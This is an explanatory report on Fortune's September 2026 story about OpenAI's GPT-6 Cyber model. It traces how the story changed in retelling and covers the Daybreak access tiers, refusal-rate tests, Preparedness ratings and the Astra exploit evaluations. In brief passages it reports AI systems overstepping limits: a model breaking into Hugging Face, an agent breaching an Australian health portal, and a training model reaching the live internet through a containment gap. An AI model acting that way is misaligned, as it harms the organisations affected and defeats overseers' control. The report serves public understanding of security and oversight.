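# The September 2026 report that OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Cyber

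## What was reported, and the background needed to follow it

GPT-6 Cyber is an artificial-intelligence model for computer-security work. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 November 2026. Six weeks earlier, on 24 September, Forlini (2026) reported in the business magazine Fortune, in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, that OpenAI would preview the model within weeks, along with a new, as yet unnamed product to help customers deploy it. Forlini cited unnamed people familiar with the plans. The Ukrainian news agency UNN repeated the story in *OpenAI is preparing to launch the GPT-6 Cyber cybersecurity model* (2026), as did many other outlets. When OpenAI released the model, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small group of approved customers could use it, because it might help attackers.

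### From a flaw to its fix

Suppose a small company sells appointment software to dental clinics. When a patient logs in and opens the page for her next visit, the page's address ends in her booking number. The server checks that she has logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the booking is hers. If she changes the number in the address, she can see another patient's name, telephone number and treatment. The missing check is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that someone could use to make software do something its owner does not allow.

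So far nobody has come to harm, and perhaps nobody has noticed. An **exploit** is working code, or a set of steps, that uses the vulnerability. Here a few lines would do, enough to ask for one booking after another and save the replies. As long as the software company knows nothing of the flaw, it is a **zero-day**, and no fix exists because the only people who could write one have no reason to. (The name counts the days they have had to work on it.)

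Then a security researcher happens to find the flaw and reports it to the company, attaching the exploit as proof. The programmers add the missing check, a correction called a **patch**, and release a new version. The patch protects a clinic only once the clinic installs it. A clinic that waits a month to update is vulnerable for that month, and outsiders can now find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

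*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code inside web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, and an attacker could have used the error to reach memory that should have been off limits. OpenAI's researchers found the flaw with an earlier cyber model, confirmed it themselves and reported it to Google before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google fixed it and assigned it a CVE number, the label the industry uses to track publicly known vulnerabilities. An attacker would generally have needed a second vulnerability to get further, and the model had found one too. Two or more exploits that work in sequence are called an exploit chain.

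### One skill, two uses

The honest researcher and a thief would do the same work on the clinic's website until nearly the end. Both would look for the missing check and write code to exploit it. They differ in whether they have the owner's permission and in what they do with the result.

A description of a flaw can tell programmers what to fix, but a working exploit confirms that the flaw is real. Defenders need that confirmation because large programs are full of code that looks dangerous but turns out to be harmless. The exploit also shows how much damage the flaw could do, which helps maintainers with a long list decide what to fix first. Once they have written the patch, they can run the exploit again to see whether it fails.

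Companies pay people to attack their systems. **Penetration testing** means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In red teaming, a related exercise, the testers act as a real adversary would. The paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that security professionals have long embraced such methods, while most AI developers avoid offensive work of any kind. It treats attacks by AI agents (models that use software tools and take many steps on their own) as inevitable, and concludes that defenders need agents with the same skills. OpenAI reasons similarly and adds that approved defenders should have the strongest models before attackers can use comparable ones at scale.

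The argument depends on two conditions that no model can guarantee. The first is that only the people who are supposed to have the skill have it, which is the worry behind the restricted release that Shao described. The second is that maintainers can patch flaws as fast as the tool finds them. If they can't, the list of unpatched flaws grows and becomes worth stealing.

The **authorised scope** of a security test is the set of systems and actions that the owner or tester has permitted. A clinic that hires a tester might allow attacks on its booking website but not on its live patient records, and it cannot permit attacks on the company that hosts its servers. A human tester who goes outside the scope risks a lawsuit or worse. With an AI agent, the limit has to come from the model's training or from software that blocks forbidden actions. OpenAI advises its security customers to write down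 what they authorise and to enforce it with technical permissions.

### What a cyber model changes

*OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) notes that honest defensive work can look like the activity that developers train their models to restrict. For example, a hired tester and an attacker could write the same request for help with an exploit. This creates two barriers for defenders.

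The first is inside the model, which learns in training to decline certain requests. Such a **refusal** can occur even when the user has good reasons for asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's general-purpose model of September 2026, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can be stricter with users whom the company has flagged as a possible high risk.

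The second barrier is a set of filters around the model, which OpenAI calls system-level safeguards. They include classifiers, separate programs that sort traffic into acceptable and suspect, and they can stop a request that the model would have answered. OpenAI concedes that its filters for security requests also block legitimate defensive work. The two barriers operate independently, so with the filters off, OpenAI's general-purpose models still refuse some requests that could help either attackers or defenders, such as running a penetration test on a live system.

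Defenders have complained that AI models refuse their requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not only OpenAI's. In one case, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Alex Goller, an architect at the security firm Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine for *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the people responding to the break-in had been unable to use frontier models. Goller was commenting from outside the incident, but his account is consistent with what OpenAI says about its filters.

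A **cyber model** is a general-purpose model that OpenAI has trained further, partly to make it better at specialised work such as finding zero-days and building exploit chains, and partly to make it refuse less. GPT-6 Cyber is based on GPT-6 Astra. In its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI adds the aim that the model should find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Refusals are a crude safeguard, but a model with fewer of them needs something else to keep it to targets its user is allowed to attack.

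The extra training changes both skill and willingness, so a cyber model can outscore the general-purpose model it is based on without being more capable. Suppose the general-purpose model completes none of ten exploit tasks and the cyber model completes nine. The cyber model may know more, or the general-purpose model may have been able to do all nine but refused. Measuring how much of the improvement is new ability requires a test that separates skill from willingness.

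### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI supplies its cyber models through Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that organisations and individual practitioners must apply to join, and does not offer them to the public. According to OpenAI's help centre, the programme, also called Trusted Access for Cyber (possibly an older name), is limited to authorised defensive work. It has two tiers.

**Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI recommends that most of them start there, and intends the tier for everyday security work such as looking for vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that patches work. **Daybreak Red** gives approved users the cyber models for exploit development, penetration testing and other advanced research. OpenAI presents both tiers as serving defence, although security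 teams traditionally use blue for defenders and red for attackers.

| Kind of access | Models | Filters on security requests | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | General-purpose | In force | In force |
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose | Lifted for approved work | In force |
| Daybreak Red | Cyber models | Reduced, with monitoring and some blocking | Reduced by further training |

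OpenAI's descriptions of Blue do not quite agree. The company introduces the tier as one "with safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", then says a few paragraphs later that Blue access removes the guardrails. In its help centre, it says that usage policies and other safeguards still apply. These statements are consistent if Blue removes the filters that would otherwise block users' security requests, but the model can still refuse requests and OpenAI still supervises use.

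The model behind a tier can also change. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation gives developers a single label for the tier's current cyber model, so OpenAI can switch to a newer model without customers having to change their software. The label has pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber. When the new model came out, only selected Red customers received it, and OpenAI said the rest would follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI also staggered the release of Astra, which went on general sale in September. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful security capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

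### High and Critical capability

Much of OpenAI's caution follows from a rating under its **Preparedness Framework**, the company's policy for deciding when a model's abilities have become dangerous enough to need special protection. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research, and it has two levels, High and Critical. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

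OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model **High** in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have taken sensible precautions, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The main danger at this level is the volume of attacks. A gang that once needed a specialist to spend a week on each clinic could attack a hundred clinics at once, using methods already familiar to the specialist.

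As with High, a model can reach **Critical** in either of two ways. It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Critical therefore differs from High in its combination of harder targets, new methods and independence from human guidance.

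OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes the threshold in plainer words. It says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them, with no need for human direction at every stage. This version is less precise because it omits the phrases about critical systems and every level of severity. Someone who reads only this version could think the threshold is lower than the one in the policy.

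At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development only until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, tightened its security controls and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. It released Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating, as ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

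The definitions may change, since the Free Press Journal reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. That same month, however, the company had repeated the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word. OpenAI also applies the policy to itself. A group of its leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The level they settle on describes what a model could do, not how likely it is to misbehave.

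## The press report and how it changed in retelling

Forlini made eight main claims in eight short paragraphs, and the support for them varied widely. The claims include the terms DevDay, which is OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and alpha testing, an early trial in which a few chosen users try software before its release.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | What a reader could check on 24 September |
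|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will preview GPT-6 Cyber in the coming weeks | "Multiple sources familiar with the plans" | Nothing |
| It will also unveil a product to help customers deploy the model | No separate attribution | Nothing |
| The product will automate work, help patch vulnerabilities and give OpenAI more oversight of use | No attribution | Nothing |
| A limited number of Daybreak Red customers already have the model for alpha testing | "The source" | Nothing |
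| GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's fourth cyber model of 2026 | Links to OpenAI's announcements | The three earlier models |
| OpenAI will spend $1 billion subsidising its security products for critical services | OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI will ship a dozen or more other products at DevDay, most of them unrelated to security | "Another source familiar with the program" | The date of the conference |
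| OpenAI has frozen major launches for two weeks, except for the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and Luna | "The source", apparently the same person | OpenAI's release notes, in part |

Forlini first cites only "multiple sources", then attributes the alpha testing to "the source" without saying which one. The article attributes the DevDay plans to "another source", who may or may not belong to the first group. The whole article could therefore rest on two people.

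Forlini describes the new product in some detail, but her claims about it have the weakest attribution. She compares it with ChatGPT, which many people use to reach OpenAI's general-purpose models. The comparison could come from a source or be her own analysis.

### What unnamed sources can establish

When a reporter cites people "familiar with the plans", readers have to trust the reporter's judgment that those people were in a position to know. The phrase could describe an OpenAI employee, a customer bound by a confidentiality agreement, or someone at a partner company who saw one slide about the plans. Several sources are stronger evidence than one if each learned of the plan separately, but sources who all attended the same meeting will repeat any errors made there.

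Sources also have reasons for talking. Reuters noted in its version, which KSL ran as *OpenAI to preview GPT-6 Cyber within days, Fortune reports*, that Australia had announced the same day that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A story about new tools for defenders was better news for the company. That isn't evidence that OpenAI planted the story, but readers can't rule it out without knowing who talked.

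Forlini's article in Fortune could establish, at most, that OpenAI intended to preview GPT-6 Cyber and a product soon. Even a well-placed source can only describe current plans, so the article could still have been accurate when published if OpenAI had cancelled the model in October.

Later events support some of this, though not every correct detail is strong evidence of inside knowledge. OpenAI had already released three cyber models that year, each named after a general-purpose version, and GPT-6 Astra was three weeks old. An outsider with no sources might have guessed that a GPT-6 Cyber would follow in the autumn. The product was harder to guess because, according to Forlini, OpenAI had never offered one like it. OpenAI later presented such products, which is better evidence that her sources knew something.

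The claim about alpha testing is partly confirmed too. In the release-day statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, OpenAI said that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were already using the model. The company had also adjusted the model's safeguards after tests involving Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment. Some outsiders evidently had GPT-6 Cyber before 5 November, but Forlini's one source is still the only evidence that any of them had it by 24 September.

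OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the story to Reuters, which wrote that the company "did not immediately respond" to a request "outside regular business hours". Reuters published before it had an answer. Unlike a refusal to comment, the lack of a response doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read the question and chosen not to answer it.

The timing makes OpenAI's lack of response even less informative. Fortune's article is time-stamped 6:29 p.m. Eastern. KSL, a news site in Utah, posted the Reuters dispatch at 4:58 p.m., which is 29 minutes later if that time is local. It was then about 4 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so Reuters was probably going by East Coast office hours. KSL updated its page 53 minutes after posting it, and the line about the missing response was still there. Forlini does not mention asking OpenAI for comment.

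### From "coming weeks" to "within days"

Forlini expected the preview "in the coming weeks", but Reuters put it "within days". Reuters also said that, according to Fortune, OpenAI could unveil the model at DevDay the following Tuesday. Forlini's article contains neither statement.

A small misreading could explain both. After six paragraphs on GPT-6 Cyber, Forlini wrote that OpenAI "also plans to ship a dozen or more other products" at the conference. A hurried reader could take "also" and "other" to mean that the model would ship there too. DevDay was five days away, which would explain "within days".

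The Straits Times' *OpenAI to preview GPT-6 Cyber within days, Fortune reports* (2026) has the same Reuters text under a three-point summary labelled as AI-generated. Reuters wrote that OpenAI "is set to" preview the model and attributed this to Fortune. In the summary, OpenAI "will" preview it within days, and Fortune isn't mentioned. The summary also refers to OpenAI launching "products", where Fortune and Reuters reported only one, though the plural turned out to be correct, presumably by chance.

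UNN's article gives two timetables. The body repeats Fortune's "in the coming weeks", while the summary at the top adds that "the release is expected before DevDay on September 29". The page description of UNN's Russian edition, *OpenAI готовит к запуску модель кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), has the same sentence, so the English translation did not introduce the date. The summary also describes a preview as a release. Someone in a security team who saw only the summary might have expected to apply for the model within the week.

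Business Today, an Indian magazine, combined the two versions, saying OpenAI would preview the model in the coming weeks, potentially at DevDay. The Egyptian site El Balad said the unveiling would come within a few days, at DevDay or perhaps earlier, with the official launch in the coming months. Both credited Fortune. None of these outlets cited its own source for OpenAI's plans, so their stories amount to a single report.

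### Changes of meaning

Some retellings also changed the purpose of the product and the programme. Forlini wrote that the product would give OpenAI "more oversight into how its models are being used, to monitor for safety", meaning that OpenAI would watch its customers in case one of them or the model did something dangerous. UNN's English version says the product gives OpenAI "greater control over how its models are used for security monitoring", which means that customers do the monitoring as part of their ordinary security work and OpenAI controls how they do it.

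The cause is probably a double translation, from English into Ukrainian or Russian and back. Both languages generally use one word for "safety" and "security", and their word *kontrol* can mean checking as well as control. Other changes also suggest translation. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, becomes "Dali Raich", and the "rogue" agents in Forlini's article become "unauthorized". Forlini wrote that OpenAI was preparing to "preview" the model, but UNN's version, which is in quotation marks, says "unveil".

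The difference matters to customers. A company that lets OpenAI observe its security work has to ask what OpenAI will see and how long it will keep the data. If OpenAI can also control the work, the company has to ask whether OpenAI could stop a test halfway through, but Forlini's article supports only the concern about observation.

UNN also misread "application-only", which Forlini used to mean that customers have to apply to join Daybreak. UNN kept the phrase for Daybreak Red but wrote that Daybreak Blue is "intended only for applications", as if the tier were for software. Business Today described Daybreak Red as designed for alpha testing, although testing GPT-6 Cyber was only one use of that tier.

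One Spanish site called GPT-6 Cyber OpenAI's first cyber model. Forlini had called it the fourth, and on 10 August OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber as "our latest cybersecurity-specific model", which implies earlier ones. The Spanish site may have misapplied the phrase "first-of-its-kind product" from Fortune's headline.

### Did Fortune change its text?

Reuters credited the DevDay timing to Fortune within about half an hour, so it may have read an earlier version of the article that Fortune later revised.

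The strongest hint is in the article's web address, which contains "launching" and ends in "devday", though neither word appears in the headline. Publishing software usually builds an address from an early headline and keeps it when an editor rewrites the headline, so somebody at Fortune may have linked the model to the conference, possibly only in an unpublished draft.

A second hint is that El Balad attributes to Fortune's sources a two-step timetable that is in neither Forlini's text nor the Reuters dispatch. But El Balad also includes survey results from the consultancy EY and a name for OpenAI's billion-dollar subsidy campaign, neither of which is in Forlini's text. It clearly drew on at least one other article, and the timetable may have come from there.

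Fortune's page has no note of an update or correction, but this is weak evidence against a revision because news sites sometimes change a text without saying so. UNN's article of the following day already has "in the coming weeks", so any change of wording happened within about a day. The misreading of "also" and "other" would explain the evidence without a revision. Only a copy of the page saved in its first half hour could settle whether Fortune revised its article, and without one the revision is a guess.

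### DevDay on 29 September

OpenAI had announced well in advance that DevDay would take place in San Francisco on 29 September. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) says the event came while OpenAI was facing scrutiny over AI safety. A model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities would have suited the occasion.

OpenAI did not present GPT-6 Cyber at DevDay, as far as its own pages show. The event page advertises new models, tools and agents and describes the sessions, but does not mention GPT-6 Cyber. The page is mainly about sessions, so the omission proves little by itself. OpenAI's list of releases, as it appeared in late October, is only slightly better evidence. It includes GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company launched at DevDay, and omits GPT-6 Cyber, but it also omits GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had been available since August.

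Detailed accounts of the day strengthen the case. 凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, covers 25 releases item by item in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), and Shivam (2026) set out to list everything OpenAI announced in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*. The headline items in both are Dots (personal agents that keep working in the background), GPT-6.1 Sol, a shared workspace and a $500 monthly subscription. Computer security came up in connection with a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Shivam reports built exploits more successfully than GPT-6 Sol but less successfully than Astra.

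OpenAI's wording on 5 November, "We're introducing GPT-6 Cyber", would also be odd for a model it had already shown on stage. Someone may have mentioned the model in passing in one of the DevDay sessions, but an unveiling of the kind Reuters described almost certainly did not happen there.

Forlini's source was largely right about the conference. The source had said there would be a dozen or more products, and 凤凰网 counted 25 items, although many were updates to existing products or changes to subscriptions. Most had nothing to do with security, as the source had also said. One exception was Codex Security Cloud, which continuously scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and prepares tested fixes.

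Codex Security Cloud makes the report's accuracy slightly harder to judge, because Forlini's unnamed product was also supposed to automate work and help patch vulnerabilities. If this was the product her sources meant, it arrived five days after her report. But they described a way to deploy GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the November security products fit that description better.

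The launch freeze is plausible too. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, shows several launches on 10 September, exactly two weeks before the article. They included a test version of a service for building agents and the general release of a voice model, GPT-Live 1, to developers. In OpenAI's list of releases, the next entry after GPT-Live 1 is GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the exception that the source named. One would expect this gap if there had been a freeze, but the list is selective and may omit a launch in between.

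### Predicted and actual dates

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, 42 days after Forlini's article and 37 days after DevDay. It presented two security products, Daybreak Red Team and Daybreak Defense Factory, on 12 November, 49 days after the article.

| Version | Expected timing | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Preview in the coming weeks | Released after six weeks |
| Reuters | Preview within days, possibly at DevDay | Wrong |
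| UNN's summary | Release before DevDay | Wrong by more than five weeks |
| Business Today | Preview in the coming weeks, potentially at DevDay | Right about the weeks, wrong about DevDay |
| El Balad | Unveiling in a few days, launch in the coming months | Wrong about the unveiling, roughly right about the launch |

Fortune's version held up best, partly because it made the least specific prediction. "In the coming weeks" has no agreed length. Most people would accept three weeks and many would accept six, but a customer who had set aside the second half of October to try the model would have found it still unreleased. If Forlini's sources had said "by the end of October", they would have been wrong by five days.

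Her word "preview" was also reasonably accurate, since the restricted release on 5 November was closer to a preview than to an ordinary launch. The day before, OpenAI had announced research it had done with GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Counting from that announcement would shorten the wait by one day.

The article was less accurate about the product. Forlini expected one, alongside the model, and OpenAI presented two, a week after it.

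### The pause in September

On 20 September, four days before the article, a model OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a gap in the restrictions that should have kept it offline. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further for weaknesses.

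OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* and UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reported. (UA.News dates the incident to 2 September, evidently a misprint for the 20th.) From then on OpenAI trained its frontier models without internet access, which it called "the responsible approach" in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

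The interruption therefore lasted at most eleven days, and probably less for most models, since the wider pause came some time after the first training run had stopped. IANS described the interruption on 27 September, three days after Forlini's article, so her sources may not have known about it, or may not have expected it to matter.

The pause could have delayed GPT-6 Cyber. A cyber model needs extra training, and OpenAI has to evaluate the model before releasing it. If either the training or the evaluation was unfinished in late September, and if OpenAI counted the model among its most capable, that work would have stopped.

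Both conditions are uncertain. The pause evidently did not cover products already on sale, because on 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI launched Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own browser. OpenAI had not released GPT-6 Cyber, but some customers were already using it if Forlini's source was right, and the company has not said whether the pause covered it. OpenAI did say that it would not resume training the particular model that had reached the internet, but nothing connects that model with GPT-6 Cyber.

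The dates don't show whether the pause delayed the release either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber 35 days after work resumed, so an eleven-day interruption could explain only part of the wait, unless it led to further checks that took longer. OpenAI may have spent some of the time on the safeguard changes that followed the tests with Dragos. IANS, The Geek, UA.News and Business Standard reported on the pause, but none linked it to the release date. The reason for that date is unknown. OpenAI may not have been late at all, since the only deadline it missed was the one that Reuters and UNN had added.

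## What OpenAI's own documents already showed

Readers could check Fortune's 24 September story against material OpenAI had already published. Since April, the company had announced three cyber models and explained why it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. None of the announcements names GPT-6 Cyber, but a careful reader could have worked out roughly when such a model would come and how OpenAI would rate it.

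### Three cyber models in four months

OpenAI did not yet have such a model when it published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), but it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, where a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company also promised a tiered access programme for defenders, which it opened in February 2026.

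GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could examine programs in the compiled form that computers run, without the source code that programmers write. People who investigate suspicious files seldom have that code. The announcement contains no test scores. It says OpenAI was adapting its models for defenders to prepare for stronger ones "over the next few months", "starting today" with this one, so the company evidently planned a series.

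The general-purpose GPT-5.5 dates from 23 April, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the company had trained the preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI also expected to offer "even more cyber-capable models in the future", a plan that The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that month. Testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber before the preview, in what OpenAI called alpha testing. Forlini's single source described the same sequence for GPT-6 Cyber, so that claim at least was consistent with how OpenAI had handled GPT-5.5-Cyber.

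The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 22 June, was meant to be more skilled as well. (Forlini dates the model to June, which is right only for this version.) OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in large programs and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
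| ExploitGym | Turn a specified vulnerability into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* noted that these figures came from OpenAI's own testing. The company did not say how many tasks GPT-5.5 had refused, so part of the wide gap on ExploitGym may come from refusals rather than a difference in ability.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. It built the model on GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general-purpose model before Astra, and trained it to be more skilled and to refuse fewer requests. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps and one of the customers OpenAI chose to quote, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

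### Was an autumn release likely?

The published dates support several estimates for GPT-6 Cyber, depending on which earlier gap one takes as typical. The first four below start from GPT-5.6-Cyber's release on 10 August, and the last two from Astra's release on 3 September.

| Earlier gap | Length | Estimate for GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | 23 days | 2 September |
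| Full GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber | 49 days | 28 September |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber to full GPT-5.5-Cyber | 69 days | 18 October |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95 days | 13 November |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | 14 days | 17 September |
| GPT-5.5 to full GPT-5.5-Cyber | 60 days | 2 November |

Two of the six dates had already passed when Fortune published. The other four fell in the autumn, one of them the day before DevDay, so Reuters' version was wrong but not absurd. OpenAI released the model 87 days after GPT-5.6-Cyber and 63 days after Astra. The 60-day estimate was off by three days, but it rested on a single precedent, and nobody in September had a reason to prefer it to the others.

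The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber offers a rougher check on the timing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, Sol went to 20 government-approved partners in June, so GPT-5.6-Cyber followed six to ten weeks later. The same delay after Astra would have meant a release between mid-October and mid-November.

An autumn release was therefore likely if OpenAI kept making cyber models. It had made only three, too few to be sure that it would make another, and in April it had predicted that future models would soon surpass "even the best purpose-built models" of the day. If general-purpose models were improving that fast, OpenAI might have decided that defenders no longer needed a separate cyber model.

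### The August refusal test

A test that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests why they still did. The test, called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model answers requests for advanced security work, such as building exploit chains, bypassing a login or gaining more control over a computer than the user should have.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
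| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters through Daybreak Blue raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model itself. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, refused more than four in ten requests, and security researchers had complained about it.

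The filters matter much more in everyday defence. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Sol and Astra, running under Daybreak Blue, completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The tier also raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming tasks. On the August refusal test, however, Astra under Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

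That figure was a better reason than timing to expect GPT-6 Cyber. A customer approved for the most sensitive work could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which accepted such requests but was based on an older model, or at best Astra, which was more skilled but refused nearly all of them. A cyber model based on Astra was the obvious way to offer Astra's skill without the refusals.

The 95.0% is best read as a measure of willingness, not of how well the model does the work. OpenAI describes the test as measuring how often models "respond" to requests, then reports the share that each model "completes". A model could respond to a hired tester's request for an exploit against the dental clinics' booking page with plausible code that fails when she runs it. OpenAI does not give the number of requests in the announcement or say whether anyone ran the resulting code.

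The Next Web also described the main change as one of compliance rather than "raw intelligence". That is a fair account of the refusal test, but it omits that OpenAI also tried to train the model to be more skilled, with mixed results.

### Where the specialised training did not help

GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on two of the four skill tests in the August announcement. One was ExploitGym. In the other, OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source program and asked for exploits with the greatest possible impact and a written account of the findings. Graders assessed how serious the flaws were and whether the model had judged their severity correctly. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead to its specialised training.

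Sol won a similar test that put more weight on reporting. Each model received a codebase containing a known vulnerability and an open-ended instruction to look for flaws. It earned points for serious findings, a working demonstration and a good report. Both models outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. The missing detail would probably matter more to a volunteer maintainer who has to decide from the report whether to work on a patch than to an expert who can reproduce the flaw.

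The other test that Sol won was ExploitBench, in which a model has to develop a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit. It is harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. The standard setting allows 300 turns, or rounds of acting and seeing the result. Sol under Daybreak Blue did best within that limit and used its tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, more efficiently. It answered 2.0% of the requests on the refusal test, yet it outperformed a model that answered 95.0% of them.

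The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns. OpenAI notes in a footnote to the announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol. That would put it at a disadvantage under a fixed limit, though OpenAI does not offer this as the explanation.

Based on these results, a security team waiting for GPT-6 Cyber had reason to expect far fewer refusals than from Astra and probably better exploits, but not an improvement in everything.

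### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

On 1 September, after more automated tests and expert assessments, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), which replaced the provisional August warning about Astra with a firm rating.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but the company suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. Astra still far outperformed Sol, and used two zero-days during the test.

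OpenAI also built a test with 22 targets from software similar to what it uses in its own systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded against ten targets and Sol against one.

The expert assessments came closer to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised only for safety and to confirm the results, and were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could divide the work among as many as 64 subagents.

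After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

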